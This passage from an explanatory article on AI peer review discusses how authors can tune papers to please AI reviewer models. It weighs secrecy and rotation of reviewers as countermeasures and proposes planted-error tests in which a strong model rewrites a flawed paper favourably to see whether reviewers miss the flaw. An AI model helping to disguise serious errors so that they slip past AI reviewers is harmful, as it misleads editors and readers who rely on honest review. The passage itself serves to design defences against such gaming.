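A venue could also keep its AI reviewer secret or choose one at random from several. Secrecy makes tuning harder, but Wang, Li and colleagues point out that models share preferences, so an author can practise on a different one. Li and colleagues' 2026 results are indirect evidence about rotation. Their reviewers agreed more about which papers were good than about which had benefited from rewriting, so an author who doesn't know which model will review a paper can't count on a particular rewrite to help. But with the standard prompt, an author who used Opus and drew one of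 the five reviewers at random would still have gained 0.29 points on average. Rotation would also multiply the work of testing. At the journal with 1,000 reviews a year, testing three reviewers every two months would take longer than reviewing every paper afresh.

Planting new errors for each test keeps anyone from preparing for a particular set of test papers. Researchers have run planted-error tests on 2026 models such as GPT-5.5, but they put the errors into ordinary papers. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend checking whether important weaknesses still count against a paper after its presentation has changed. A venue could plant a serious error in a paper, have a strong model rewrite the paper as favourably as it can without correcting the error, and compare the AI reviews of the two versions. If the reviewer noticed the error only in the first version, or noticed it in both but scored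 the second much higher, its results on ordinary papers would be a poor guide to how it will review papers by authors who have practised on it.
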